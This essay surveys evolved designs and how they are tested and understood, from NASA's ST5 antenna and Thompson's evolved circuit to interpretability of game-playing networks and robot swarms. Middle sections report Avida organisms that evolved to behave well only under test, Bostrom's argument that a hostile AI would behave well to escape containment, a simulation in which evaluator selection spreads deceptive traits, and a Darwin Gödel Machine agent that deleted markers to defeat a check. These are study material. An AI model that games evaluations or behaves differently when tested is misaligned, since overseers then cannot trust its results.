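NASA's Space Technology 5 mission (ST5) put an evolved design through the whole course of testing, from simulation to space. It consisted of three satellites of about 25 kg each, which needed antennas to communicate with the ground. A laboratory at New Mexico State University had the contract for these and designed a quadrifilar helix, made of four spiral wires, by conventional methods. A second group, based largely at NASA, evolved antennas in parallel. Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2003), in *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, list the main requirements:

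- The antenna had to transmit at 8,470 MHz and receive at about 7,209 MHz.
- Its voltage standing wave ratio (VSWR), a measure of how much signal bounces back where the antenna meets its cable, had to be below 1.2 for transmitting and 1.5 for receiving. A value of 1 means no reflection.
- Its gain had to be at least 0 dBic at every angle between 40° and 80° from its axis, all the way round. This means at least the strength of an ideal antenna that radiates equally in all directions.
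- It had to weigh less than 165 g and fit in a cylinder 15.24 cm high and wide.

In the version that produced the group's first candidate for flight, the genotype was a small program of commands that either add a piece of wire or turn the direction of building. It described one arm, and the software made four copies of that arm to complete the antenna. A standard electromagnetic simulator then supplied the values for a score, which evolution tried to minimise:

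F = V × G × O

V is the product of the two VSWR values after adjustment. The transmitting value v becomes v + 2(v − 1.15) if it is above 1.15, and the receiving value becomes v + 2(v − 1.25) if it is above 1.25. Any value below 1.1 counts as 1.1. An antenna exactly at the specified limits would have a V of 1.3 × 2.0 = 2.6, while the best possible V is 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21. The formula therefore rewarded designs that were well inside the limits, but gave no further reward for lowering either value below 1.1. G starts at 1 and grows with every shortfall in gain below 0.5 dBic, checked at 5° intervals. O also starts at 1 and grows by 0.1 for each direction in which the gain is below about zero.

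The mission required only 0 dBic, and the extra half decibel allowed for errors in the simulation. To account for imprecise manufacture, the software evaluated each design several times with small random changes to its angles and wire thicknesses, and kept the worst score. Like Jakobi's randomised simulations, this favoured designs that did not depend on details the builders could not reproduce. To save time, the simulator treated the satellite's surface as an infinite flat plane, so the group checked promising designs again on a plane of the real size and shape.

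Lohn and colleagues then built the best antenna and measured it at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in an anechoic chamber, a room that absorbs radio reflections. They call it fully compliant with the requirements, but its measured VSWR was slightly above the limits. They attributed this to a mismatch in the test equipment and predicted that correcting it would bring the values within specification.

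This antenna never flew, because the mission moved to a much lower orbit while it was going through flight qualification. The antennas now also needed a gain of at least −5 dBic between 0° and 40° from the axis. Linden, Hornby and colleagues explain that the old design could not meet this requirement because the symmetry of its four identical arms left no signal along the axis. They switched to a single unbranched arm, changed the gain formula and replaced O with a term that rewarded even coverage all round, since the satellites would spin. The revised score aimed for 2 dBic at the angles where the mission needed 0. Within a month they had a new antenna, which met the requirements in chamber tests.

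On a mock-up of the satellite, two helical antennas together were 38% efficient, one helical and one evolved antenna 80%, and two evolved antennas 93%. The contractor had designed the helical antenna for the original orbit, which may have put it at a disadvantage. In *Human-competitive evolved antennas*, Lohn, Hornby and Linden (2008) claim more modestly that their first two evolved designs performed comparably to the helical antenna.

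Before launch, every component of ST5 had to pass qualification tests. *Space Technology 5*, by Carlisle and Webb, describes how engineers then tested the assembled satellites for electromagnetic interference and exposed them to vibration, shock, and heat and cold in a vacuum. Following the team's rule, "test as you fly", the testers used the same ground system as the mission's operators and, as far as possible, the same commands and procedures. The satellites went into orbit on 22 March 2006 and worked until the mission ended on 30 June. Each carried one evolved antenna and one helix. Carlisle and Webb report that the evolved antennas, the first evolved hardware in space, were used extensively and "performed very well".

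The satellites' conventionally designed sun sensors gave more trouble than the evolved part, which looked far stranger but had no reported faults. In orbit, the sensors registered several pulses per rotation instead of one. Qualification had missed the fault, and the manufacturer reproduced it on the ground only after it had appeared in orbit. The team had to work around it with new software and restrictions on manoeuvres.

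### Why an antenna is easy to test

The antenna, like the evolved bridge that Ronald and Sipper would not cross, is a fixed object that engineers can check however odd it looks. Physicists understand radio waves well enough to simulate an antenna that no engineer would have drawn, and to see at once that a symmetrical one would fail in the new orbit. So although the design came from an emergent process, known theory still covered its behaviour, and Ronald and Sipper find such theory missing for a neural network.

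The requirements were also few and numerical. At 5° intervals, the half of the sky above an antenna contains 19 × 72 = 1,368 directions, and engineers can check the gain in each one at both frequencies. Gain changes smoothly with direction, so they can also estimate it for the directions in between. Testers can only sample a robot controller's behaviour, because a controller with eight sensors that each distinguish ten levels can receive 10<sup>8</sup> different sets of readings at any moment and 10<sup>16</sup> different pairs of successive sets. A small change in the readings may also send the robot the other way, so a test result may not hold for similar readings.

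An antenna is also passive, so it cannot change how it radiates in response to being in an anechoic chamber. But anything that senses its surroundings might behave differently during a test than afterwards.

### Ofria's test environment

Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, ran into this problem while studying how digital organisms adapt to high mutation rates, particularly how they become robust against harmful mutations. Organisms can gain faster copying from logic tasks, and he wanted to exclude that effect from the experiment. Lehman and colleagues relate that he set the system to pause whenever a mutation occurred, measure the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and delete the mutant if it copied itself faster than its parent.

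Replication rates stayed level at first, as Ofria expected, and then began to rise. He eventually found that the test environment always gave the organisms the same inputs, and that they had evolved to stop replicating in response to them. The test therefore showed no improvement, even though the organisms replicated quickly on the varied inputs of the normal environment. Lehman and colleagues compare this to playing dead in front of a predator. The organisms needed no notion of a test, because selection kept mutants that survived it by replicating slowly on its inputs and still replicated quickly on all others.

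Ofria then drew the test inputs at random from the same distribution as the normal ones. This helped, but replication rates still rose slowly. Organisms used the randomness of their inputs to perform the tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and if it passed, it could gain from the task later. The system tested only mutants, so the organism's exact copies would have faced no further test.

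Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and removing, as the experiment ran, any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors. Slowing down during a single test presumably no longer helped an organism, because the check now covered replication over generations. This fix was possible because Ofria could observe every organism and delete it immediately, while someone who sells robots can rarely do either.

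### When a test joins the selection criterion

Ofria intended his test to hold one trait constant, but because it decided which organisms survived, it became part of the selection criterion and the population adapted to it. The anechoic chamber did not influence the evolution of the ST5 antennas, because the search had finished before anyone built an antenna. If the group had kept evolving new antennas until one passed in the chamber, the chamber would also have become part of the selection criterion.

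A simple calculation shows what this does to the statistics of clean trials. Suppose that a variant gains by doing something forbidden on a fraction f of occasions, in proportion to f, but must first get through n independent trials without doing it. Its expected gain is proportional to

f (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>,

which is greatest when f = 1/(n + 1). With a single trial, the best fraction is one half, as in the example that Lehman and colleagues give. With 299 trials it is 1 in 300, and a variant that misbehaves that often passes 37% of the time. Selection therefore tends to push misbehaviour down to about the level at which the test stops detecting it.

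That is still a large improvement and a good reason to run many trials. But the benefit depends on the trials being indistinguishable from normal use. When the test inputs were always the same, a variant could behave perfectly on those inputs and in any way at all on others, so repeating the test would not have helped.

*Treacherous turns in the wild* (Muehlhauser, 2021) connects Ofria's organisms with a warning by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom considers a plan to keep a very capable AI in a restricted environment and release it only if it behaves well there. He argues that the plan is flawed because a hostile AI would also behave well in order to get out. The outcome is similar in both cases, but Bostrom's AI understands its situation and plans ahead, while an Avida program merely descends from programs that survived. Ofria's result shows that good behaviour limited to the test can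 arise without any intention to deceive. But this took many generations of exposure to the test, which a system capable of planning might not need.

### A simulation of evolving values

A population need not respond to the test at all for testing to go wrong. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, models a population of AI systems, each of which holds a set of "beliefs". Every belief has two numbers: an alignment signal, which is how good it looks to an evaluator, and a true value, which is how much good or harm it does in the world. A belief is "deceptive" if its signal is positive and its true value negative. In each generation:

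1. The evaluator puts a set of questions to every system. Each question activates some of the system's beliefs.
2. The system's score is the average alignment signal of the activated beliefs.
3. Systems with higher scores are more likely to become parents, and offspring inherit their parents' beliefs.
4. In some versions, mutation replaces some inherited beliefs with others drawn at random.

True value never affects reproduction directly. It matters only through ρ, the correlation between signal and value across all possible beliefs. In the simplest version, both numbers follow a normal distribution centred on zero, and the expected share of deceptive beliefs at the start is

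1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π.

This gives a deceptive share of 25% when ρ = 0, about 10% when ρ = 0.8 and zero when ρ = 1. After selection without mutation, the share rose to about 35% at ρ = 0 and remained zero at ρ = 1. The average true value was −0.03 at ρ = 0 and 0.40 at ρ = 1, but the final test scores stayed near 0.4 for all values of ρ, so nobody could have distinguished the useless populations from the good ones by the scores alone.

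Eicher next drew beliefs from three clusters: benign ones with high signal and high value, neutral ones, and deceptive ones that looked as good as the benign ones but did harm. When only 10% of beliefs came from the deceptive cluster, the final populations contained 32% deceptive beliefs. Selection probably caused only part of this increase, since some beliefs from the neutral cluster also combine a positive signal with a negative value and count as deceptive. Adding mutation under strong selection raised the test score from 0.70 to 0.96. With mutation, stronger selection was also associated with a slightly lower true value (−0.083, compared with −0.058).

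The last set of simulations compared several changes with a baseline. Asking questions that covered more of the possible beliefs had no detectable effect on scores. Mutation alone raised scores, and so did asking questions that closely resembled one another. Two other changes were meant to improve evaluation. One was a "dynamic" test that replaced weak questions with new ones, such as questions targeting deceptive beliefs that had become common. The other was an improving evaluator, which gradually raised the correlation between signal and true value. The combined version used both of these changes and mutation.

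| Change | Effect on test score | Effect on true value |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic test | None detected | −0.060 |
| Improving evaluator | −0.101 | +0.048 (borderline) |
| Both, with mutation | None detected | +0.122 |

The improving evaluator also reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points, and the combination reduced it by 8.7 points. Eicher concludes that no single change is sufficient and that combining them improves all three measures. The results support only two of these improvements, because the combined version's test score was indistinguishable from the baseline's.

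Eicher counts the improving evaluator's lower scores as a serious drawback, since developers need models that score well. But a designer who cares about true value could accept them, because a more accurate evaluator should give lower marks to systems that had been scoring well on harmful beliefs. In the combined version, mutation probably helped by supplying new beliefs for the better evaluator to select. The dynamic test's contribution is less clear, as it lowered true value when used alone. Eicher did not test the changes in pairs, so mutation and a better evaluator might have done as well without the dynamic test.

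### What carries over to trained AI

Eicher matches each part of the model to a practice in AI development. Developers build new models from older ones or reuse their data, which corresponds to inheritance. Changes to the data or the training correspond to mutation, and benchmark results act as selection because high-scoring models attract use and funding. This makes it plausible that selection by test scores can spread harmful traits among AI systems, but the model's numbers should not be applied to real systems. For instance, average true value fell to zero when about a third of beliefs came from the deceptive cluster. That threshold follows almost directly from centring the benign cluster at a value of +0.7 and the deceptive one at −0.7.

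Some of the model's assumptions are doubtful for real systems. Its beliefs act independently, yet Eicher cites research in which training a language model on malicious code made it misbehave in many unrelated ways. The improving evaluator gets better because the simulation raises ρ, whereas real evaluators would have to find out how to raise it. The model's beliefs also can't respond to the presence of a test, although Eicher cites evidence that language models can often tell when they are being evaluated. Ofria's organisms, though much simpler, are a better model of this.

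Neither simulation trains neural networks directly, and direct training may fit a network to a test faster than random mutation would. A language model has also learned from a great deal of human writing, some of it about tests, so it might behave differently in a test the first time it is given one. These differences make it unwise to estimate from Avida how often such a failure will occur in AI systems, but they don't make AI systems safer to test than Avida organisms.

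The Darwin Gödel Machine provides closer evidence, because its agents run on a trained language model. The agent that deleted the tool-use markers had defeated a check that helped decide which agents became parents. The best agent's gains on the Polyglot tasks are much better evidence of real ability, because those tasks played no part in choosing it. Developers can hold back a test for any system, provided they do not retrain a system that fails and then reuse the test. This prevents a system from adapting to that test, but not from behaving differently whenever it detects that it is being tested.

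## Inspecting how an evolved system works

The ST5 group could use known physics to judge an antenna in untested conditions. With most evolved systems, the inspector has to work out an explanation from the device itself.

### Thompson's tone circuit

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) evolved a circuit on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose cells can be rewired by software. Each cell normally acts as a logic gate, which takes in 0s and 1s and outputs a 0 or a 1. Thompson used a 100-cell corner of the chip. The 1,800-bit genotype set what each cell did and how it exchanged signals with its four neighbours.

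The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This is easy with a clock, but Thompson supplied neither a clock nor any parts outside the chip. Each cell responds in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the faster tone lasts 100,000 nanoseconds. The circuit therefore had to measure times at least 20,000 times longer than its cells take to respond, which many people thought was impossible.

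Each circuit in a population of 50 ran on the real chip for five seconds while it received five bursts of each tone in random order. Its score was the difference between its average output during one tone and its average output during the other. By generation 220, the best circuit did little more than copy its input to its output. By generation 2,800, the best circuit separated the tones except for brief glitches, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson stopped the experiment after about 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks.

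He then looked for the parts the circuit needed. First he traced every path through wires and cells that led to the output and discarded everything else, which removed about half the circuit. Next, a program picked a cell at random, fixed its output at a constant 0 or 1 and measured the score again. It released the cell if the score fell and left it fixed otherwise, then tried another. In the end, 32 cells remained that could not be fixed without lowering the score.

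Some of those cells had no path to the output. One sent its result to no other cell, yet holding it at a constant value severely damaged the circuit's performance. Thompson suspected that these cells acted on their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. The circuit therefore depended on influences between cells that its wiring diagram did not show, whereas the diagram of a conventional digital design shows them all.

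The circuit also depended on its surroundings. It had evolved at about 31°C, plus or minus five degrees, and worked perfectly in that range. At 43°C, with a light bulb next to the chip, the output flickered during the 10 kHz tone. At 23.5°C, with the laboratory windows open, it flickered during the other tone. When Thompson moved the best circuit to a different part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, though another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance. The circuit also did worse on a second chip of the same type.

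### What Thompson and Layzell could explain

Thompson later analysed the circuit more thoroughly with Paul Layzell, who also evolved the circuits that became radios. They first assumed that every cell worked as the logic gate its manufacturer had intended, and drew the circuit as a logic diagram with three parts. The diagram contained loops in which a gate's output fed back into its own input with no clock to control the timing, which digital designers avoid. In this diagram, a high input breaks every loop in the first two parts by fixing a gate's output regardless of the feedback, just as an AND gate outputs 0 whenever one of its inputs is 0. Both parts stop changing within 20 nanoseconds of the input going high. The third part is a loop that holds the output steady.

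This made the circuit's success harder to understand. The output changes only in the 200 nanoseconds after the input drops, and the change depends on how long the input was high, which is 50 microseconds for one tone and 500 for the other. But according to the diagram, nothing happens in the circuit while the input is high that could measure that time.

Thompson and Layzell found this hard to believe and checked it in several ways. Power consumption fell to its resting level while the input was high. They routed internal signals to a pin one at a time and saw no activity in any loop, although doing this sometimes stopped the circuit from working. They built a detector for very short pulses, and it found none. They also simulated the logic diagram and built a copy from separate chips, but neither could distinguish the tones. The circuit therefore must have been storing the length of the input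 pulse in some physical property of the original chip that the diagram omitted.

The best clue came from the circuit's ancestors. After each pulse, the output of the first ancestor to respond to frequency oscillated at one of two rates, depending on how long the pulse had lasted. Its parent had always oscillated at the lower rate, although the two had identical logic diagrams. Thompson and Layzell found similar oscillations in the first part of the final circuit and worked out how the other two parts convert the first 100 nanoseconds of these oscillations into a steady output. This conversion requires precise signal delays. The unconnected cells all lie on or right beside the paths of those signals, and changing the delays in a simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the cells.

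The researchers never found what stores the length of the pulse. They ruled out hidden signals and self-heating, and guessed that an unknown stray capacitance slowly charges or discharges while the input is high.

Even so, they could answer the question that mattered most to an engineer, which was whether the circuit would keep working. Circuits with loops sometimes work normally for a long time and then suddenly change their behaviour, and a five-second fitness test would never reveal this. Such a failure is very unlikely in this circuit because every high half-cycle of the input returns it to a stable resting state. But without knowing the timing mechanism, nobody can calculate how the circuit will perform on another chip, so an engineer has to test it there.

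### Knocking out instructions in Avida

An experimenter can alter one instruction in an Avida program without disturbing the rest of the machine, because the program has no physical side effects such as stray capacitance. Lenski and colleagues took the first organism in one population that could perform EQU, the hardest of their logic functions, and replaced each of its 60 instructions in turn with one that does nothing. EQU disappeared in 35 of the 60 cases. Of those 35 instructions, 22 were also necessary for simpler functions, and three were necessary for the program to copy itself.

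A single mutation completed the EQU function, but nearly all the instructions it relied on were already present, and many were being used for other purposes. An inspector would therefore not find a separate EQU module to remove.

Removing instructions one at a time can undercount the ones an organism needs. In another population, an organism seemed to need only 17 instructions for EQU, although the shortest program the researchers could write by hand took 19. The organism was partly redundant. If either of two instructions can do the same job, removing only one changes nothing, and the test marks both as unnecessary. Lenski and colleagues therefore treat their counts as minimum estimates. Removing instructions in pairs would expose this kind of redundancy, but the number of combinations grows quickly, since 60 instructions form 1,770 pairs, 34,220 triples and about 10<sup>18</sup> possible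 sets in all.

Thompson's search handles duplicates better because it leaves each harmless cell fixed while it tries the next. Once one duplicate is disabled, the circuit depends on the other. However, some cells had effects too small for the program to measure, so it fixed them one after another until the circuit was noticeably worse. Thompson had to finish the search by hand, watching an oscilloscope for several minutes at a time.

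Both methods also depend on the inputs that the experimenter supplies. Code that acts only on rare inputs appears to have no function if none of those inputs occurs during the test, so a knockout study can miss the same behaviour that ordinary testing misses.

### Beer's circle-catching agent

Knockouts reveal which parts matter but not how they work together over time. For that, Beer (2003), in *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent*, used the mathematics of dynamical systems, which describes how the state of a system changes from moment to moment. His simulated agent moves left and right while objects fall towards it. It senses them with seven distance-measuring rays, and evolution had selected it for catching circles and avoiding diamonds. It has 14 neurons, and apart from a scaling factor for the sensors, each of them obeys the equation

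τ ds/dt = −s + I + Σ w σ(s′ + θ′).

- s is the neuron's state and ds/dt is the rate at which it changes.
- I is the input from a ray, which only the seven sensory neurons receive.
- The sum runs over the neurons that send signals to this one. Each has a state s′, a bias θ′ and a connection of strength w, and σ is a function that squeezes its output into the range from 0 to 1.
- τ sets how sluggish the neuron is. With a large τ, it takes a long time to respond to a change.

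Beer first asked what the agent would do if an object stayed still. For every position of the object in the agent's field of view, he calculated the speed the agent would eventually settle at. The resulting map has regions where the agent moves towards the object, others where it moves away, and a central region where it stops.

Real objects keep falling, and the neurons lag behind what the rays detect. The agent therefore overshoots repeatedly, scanning the object from side to side. With a circle, the agent runs out of momentum in the central region and stays underneath. A diamond is wider and enlarges the regions of avoidance, which push the agent away before it can settle. Further tests with other shapes confirmed that the agent relies mainly on width.

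Beer tested this explanation by making predictions from it. The agent had mistakenly caught many shapes that were almost diamonds. Beer traced these mistakes to the point at which its scans from left and right cross, and calculated that it should also mistakenly catch diamonds in two ranges of width beyond any it had met. It did, at close to the widths he predicted. He also expected that briefly cutting a particular connection during the last scan would make the agent avoid circles, and it did.

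The agent scored 99.83% on the 24 trials used during evolution and 97.08% on 10,000 random trials, partly because it missed circles that started in two zones between the original starting positions. More trials would have revealed that weakness too, but nobody would have had much reason to test diamonds of twice the normal width. If an object stops at very close range, the agent does the reverse of its task, centring itself under a diamond and avoiding a circle.

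Beer's account still has gaps. He left one neuron out of most of the analysis because it is nearly always inactive, although removing it lowered performance on circles from about 95% to 89%. He studied only one agent, the best of many, and did not establish whether others solve the task the same way. The combined system of agent and object has 16 dimensions, which nobody can picture at once, so he had to choose projections that showed something useful.

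The paper is 35 pages long and covers 14 neurons. In *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, Clark calls the paper a "tour de force" and an example of the understanding that this approach can realistically offer. *May We Have Your Attention* reports that when researchers turned to agents that had to attend to one object among several, they first needed to understand the structure of the task.

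### Plans inside a game-playing network

Researchers have since learned to partly interpret much larger networks. Those that play games are usually trained by gradient descent rather than evolved, but they also acquire skills that nobody programmed. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined a network trained by reinforcement learning to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

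The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each of which holds one number for every square of the board. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all of them and found 59 that store planned moves. In a "box goes right" channel, for instance, a high number on a square means that the network plans to push a box to the right from there. The network builds these plans in four stages:

1. It marks the first few squares of a path beside each box and each target.
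2. It extends the paths square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked path and erase its last steps, so that another route can form.
4. Where two paths conflict, the one with the higher numbers suppresses the other.

To check this reading, the team erased what the 59 channels had stored from earlier steps, which cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. The team also tried to change the network's next move by editing the channels. This worked about 99% of the time for channels that hold the immediate next action, 86% for those that hold the paths of boxes, and only 53% for those that hold the player's path. The player's path channels matter only when the player is not pushing a box.

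In the most impressive check, the researchers used their explanation to change what the network could do. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but when they multiplied the weights that extend paths by 1.4, it solved a 40-by-40 level. They also found the same kinds of channels and weights in four other networks they had trained separately.

But they could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels, and the 10.5% loss shows that the channels outside the plan also have some effect. The system might rely on those channels more in an unusual level than it did in the test levels.

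In chess, researchers began by looking for concepts that people already use. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) describes how a team in 2022 used probes, simple formulas fitted to a network's internal activity, to find concepts such as the bishop pair in AlphaZero, which was trained without human games. A probe can find only what someone thought to look for, and it cannot show that the network uses the information. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) went further in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. They replaced Leela Chess Zero's layers with sparser ones that capture most of the computation, followed the resulting pathways through tactical positions, and intervened in the network to test their findings.

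A neat explanation can also make a system seem more orderly than it is. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) cites a network that had seen only lists of moves in the board game Othello and had learned to keep track of the board, so it seemed to have worked out the rules. Closer study found a large collection of narrow rules of thumb, one of which applied only when a player had just moved to a particular square and two particular neighbouring squares were occupied. Someone who knew only the first finding would expect the network to handle unusual positions much better than a collection of narrow rules is likely to.

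### Whether evolved systems have to be obscure

Thompson was not surprised that his circuit lacked separate modules, because nothing in his method favoured them. Human designers divide a system into parts and restrict how the parts interact, because otherwise they could not understand it well enough to design it. Selection on behaviour alone imposes no such restriction, but a researcher can add one.

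In 2013, Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson evolved small networks to detect whether an eight-pixel retina had an object in both its left and right halves. Networks selected for performance alone became tangled. When selection also favoured fewer connections, the networks became significantly more modular and adapted faster to new tasks. Many of them processed the two halves separately before combining the answers. This shows that some of the difficulty in understanding evolved networks comes from the selection criterion rather than from evolution itself. But the retina task divides naturally into two, so the result does not show that favouring fewer connections would make networks more modular on every task.

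Kumar and colleagues found a case in which the evolved network is the tidy one. It comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing their favourites from 15 at a time. A small neural network draws each picture by taking the coordinates of each pixel and returning a colour, so the picture shows everything the network can do. The activity of each neuron also forms a picture that anyone can look at.

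One lineage on the site had produced an image of a skull. Kumar and colleagues used gradient descent to train a second network, with the same architecture but random initial weights, until it drew an effectively identical skull. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network has a patchwork of internal patterns, and symmetry appears only at the output. Changing a single weight in the evolved network could open the mouth or close one eye, but in the trained network it only distorted the image. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation "fractured" and "entangled", and suspect that large language models have the same fault.

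The evidence for that wider suspicion is thin, consisting of a few small picture-drawing networks and some odd mistakes by language models. The comparison also does not show that evolution produces tidier networks than gradient descent. In earlier work that Kumar and colleagues cite, the same evolutionary algorithm produced bloated networks when it had to reproduce Picbreeder images as fixed targets. They think the route to an image matters more than the algorithm. The skull's ancestors became symmetrical long before any of them looked like a skull, and people selected them because they liked them, quite possibly for that symmetry.

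More recent work suggests that gradient descent can produce tidy networks as well. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained one network on a task and a second to compress the first network's internal activity, and rewarded the first for activity that was easy to compress. A network trained this way to draw a Picbreeder butterfly had visibly more regular neurons than one trained without the reward. With the same method, a network learning division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap round as on a clock face, reached the general solution in about a twelfth of the usual number of training steps.

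A reward for tidiness is a selection criterion, though, and as with any other, a system can evolve to satisfy it without serving its purpose. Activity that another network compresses easily may still be hard for a person to follow, so someone still has to inspect it.

### Readable code and known purpose

Evolution can also work directly on programs in a language that people read. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a program and keeps the versions that score well on an automatic test. One of its products helps to decide which machine in Google's data centres should run a new job. It gives each machine the score

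−(c + m + c/m + m/c),

where c is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would take and m is the share of its free memory. A machine on which the job would take 20% of each scores −2.4. One on which it would take 10% of the processor capacity and 40% of the memory scores −4.75, so the job goes to the first. Anyone with school algebra can see that the rule prefers machines with plenty of room and avoids using up one resource while the other lies idle. Google reported that it recovers on average 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide, and gave the ease of reading and debugging it as one reason for choosing it over a neural network.

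Readers cannot tell from the formula what it is for. It omits urgent jobs, electricity and the cost of a failed machine, and readers cannot know whether the designers handled these elsewhere, decided they did not matter or forgot them. Only someone who knows what the data centre needs can judge that.

GenProg's empty-list program was very easy to read, but only someone who knows what sorting is for can see its fault. The Darwin Gödel Machine agent's deletion of its markers was also visible in the code, and the researchers recognised it as cheating because they knew why the markers existed.

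Thompson's circuit is the opposite case. Nobody fully knows how it tells the tones apart, but its purpose can be stated in one sentence, and an oscilloscope shows whether the circuit fulfils it. Beer's agent falls between the two. His analysis showed that it catches narrow objects and avoids wide ones, which worked as long as every circle was narrower than every diamond. Whether this counts as telling circles from diamonds depends on which other falling objects the designer expects the agent to encounter.

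## Evolved, hand-designed and mixed controllers compared

Evolved controllers can exploit simulators and be hard to explain. Writing controllers by hand is safer only if hand-written ones have fewer of these faults, and researchers have rarely checked whether they do. In *Automatic Design of Robot Swarms*, a review of automatic design for large groups of robots that coordinate without a leader, Francesca and Birattari complain that studies proposing a new method typically do not compare it with existing ones.

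### Two arguments

Ronald and Sipper argue for design using the example of a cart that delivers mail by following lines painted on an office floor. The client wants the cart to visit certain areas, avoid getting stuck and leave people room to pass. The engineer lays out the lines to meet these requirements. Geometry and experience with such carts make the result predictable.

In *The Evolutionary Emergence of Socially Intelligent Agents*, Channon and Damper consider tasks for which no such theory exists. People do not understand intelligent behaviour well enough to program it, so they must either learn more about it or build a system that does more than they specified. Channon and Damper doubt that hand-built agents will ever get past a rudimentary level.

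Channon and Damper's own system, Geb, is a grid of 400 squares where agents with evolved neural networks can turn, move, fight and reproduce. It has no fitness function. In every run, the first species to dominate turned in tight circles while trying to fight and mate at the same time. "Rebels" then evolved that could turn to face these agents and hold their direction while attacking. Further species seemed to follow, but Channon and Damper could not work out what these species were doing. They concluded that the most productive next step would probably be to build systems whose behaviour is easier to understand.

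The two arguments concern different tasks. Designers have a theory of how the painted lines determine the cart's route, but no theory of how a neural network produces social intelligence. Swarms fall in between, because a person can easily write rules for one robot but usually cannot calculate what twenty robots following those rules will do.

### Flocking

Reynolds's simulated birds form a flock, although none of their three hand-written rules mentions one. Hutt, Warwick and Goodhew (2007), in *Emergent Behaviours In Autonomous Robots*, explain that the same approach produces convincing flocking in robots with simple sensors. The paper calls some evolved behaviours "doubly emergent", because evolution produces the rules and the rules produce a behaviour they do not mention. When the rules are written by hand, only the behaviour is emergent.

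Reynolds wrote his flock's three rules by hand, but nothing in them would reunite the flock if an obstacle were so wide that the birds on one side lost sight of those on the other. A designer who needs the flock to stay whole therefore has to test it with wide obstacles, just as if the rules had evolved.

Most swarm designers write rules for one robot, simulate the group, and change the rules until the group does what they want. Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues (2015) state in *AutoMoDe-Chocolate* that no general method exists for deriving the rules from the desired group behaviour. Mathematical methods exist for particular tasks, such as gathering objects into clusters, but most rely on strong assumptions. Ronald and Sipper's reason for trusting classical engineering, that its theory is well understood, therefore does not apply to most swarms with hand-written rules.

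### Spinning towards a light

Even for a single robot, a well-understood design is not always the most robust one. Valentino Braitenberg's book *Vehicles* describes a robot with two light sensors and two wheels. Each sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side, at a speed proportional to the light the sensor receives. If a lamp is on the left, the right wheel turns faster and the robot steers towards the lamp.

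Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici built robots of this type and let evolution set the strengths of the connections between sensors and wheels, to see whether it would arrive at Braitenberg's solution. Lehman and colleagues report that the evolved robots reached the light, but often in other ways. Some backed into it, and others spun towards it in loops.

A robot whose wheels turn at different speeds drives in a circle. If light changes how sharply the robot turns, the loops no longer close. Suppose the path has a radius of 20 cm on the half of each loop that heads towards the lamp, and 15 cm on the other half. The robot then finishes each loop 2 × (20 − 15) = 10 cm closer to the lamp, after driving about 110 cm.

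Evolution can find this behaviour easily, though it looks wasteful, because a very large share of the possible connection strengths makes a robot spin, and small changes then tighten or loosen the curve. Braitenberg's steering needs a delicate balance between slight left and right turns, which only a tiny share of the possible strengths provides.

Spinning was also more robust. It still worked at high motor speeds, where the hand-designed robot could not correct its course quickly enough. It coped better with differences between individual robots and left them stuck in corners less often. Its tolerance of hardware differences is probably related to how easily evolution found it. A slightly weak motor has much the same effect as a slightly different connection strength, so a behaviour that survives many changes to connection strengths should also survive many small hardware faults.

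Watson, Ficici and Pollack (2002) report in *Embodied Evolution* that their evolved controllers outperformed a hand-designed one. The controllers evolved in a population of physical robots that reproduced with one another while performing the task, so there was no simulator to exploit. A controller that suited only one robot's hardware would presumably have spread poorly. But the task was simple, and the comparison used only one hand-designed controller. A person might have written a better one, perhaps one that made the robot spin.

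### Twenty robots and four design methods

Researchers at the Université libre de Bruxelles made a broader comparison with a swarm of 20 e-pucks. These small two-wheeled robots can sense obstacles, light, the shade of the floor and other e-pucks within 70 cm. Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues (2014), in *An Experiment in Automatic Design of Robot Swarms*, tested four ways of producing the software that every robot in the swarm runs:

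- EvoStick evolves a neural network that turns 24 inputs into two wheel speeds and has 50 adjustable numbers. Each new generation consists of the 20 best networks out of 100 and 80 mutated versions of them.
- AutoMoDe-Vanilla assembles controllers from 12 hand-written modules. Six are behaviours, such as exploring, stopping or moving towards other robots, and six are conditions for switching between behaviours, such as a black floor. A controller has at most four states, each with at most four ways out. Vanilla samples combinations at random, tests them in simulation, and drops those that do significantly worse than another.
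- "Constrained" experts assembled the same modules by hand, within the same limits.
- "Free" experts wrote whatever program they liked.

Controllers built from modules are easy to read. In one example, a robot moves towards its neighbours until it reaches a black floor, then stops. Every tenth of a second, it has a 25% chance of setting off again.

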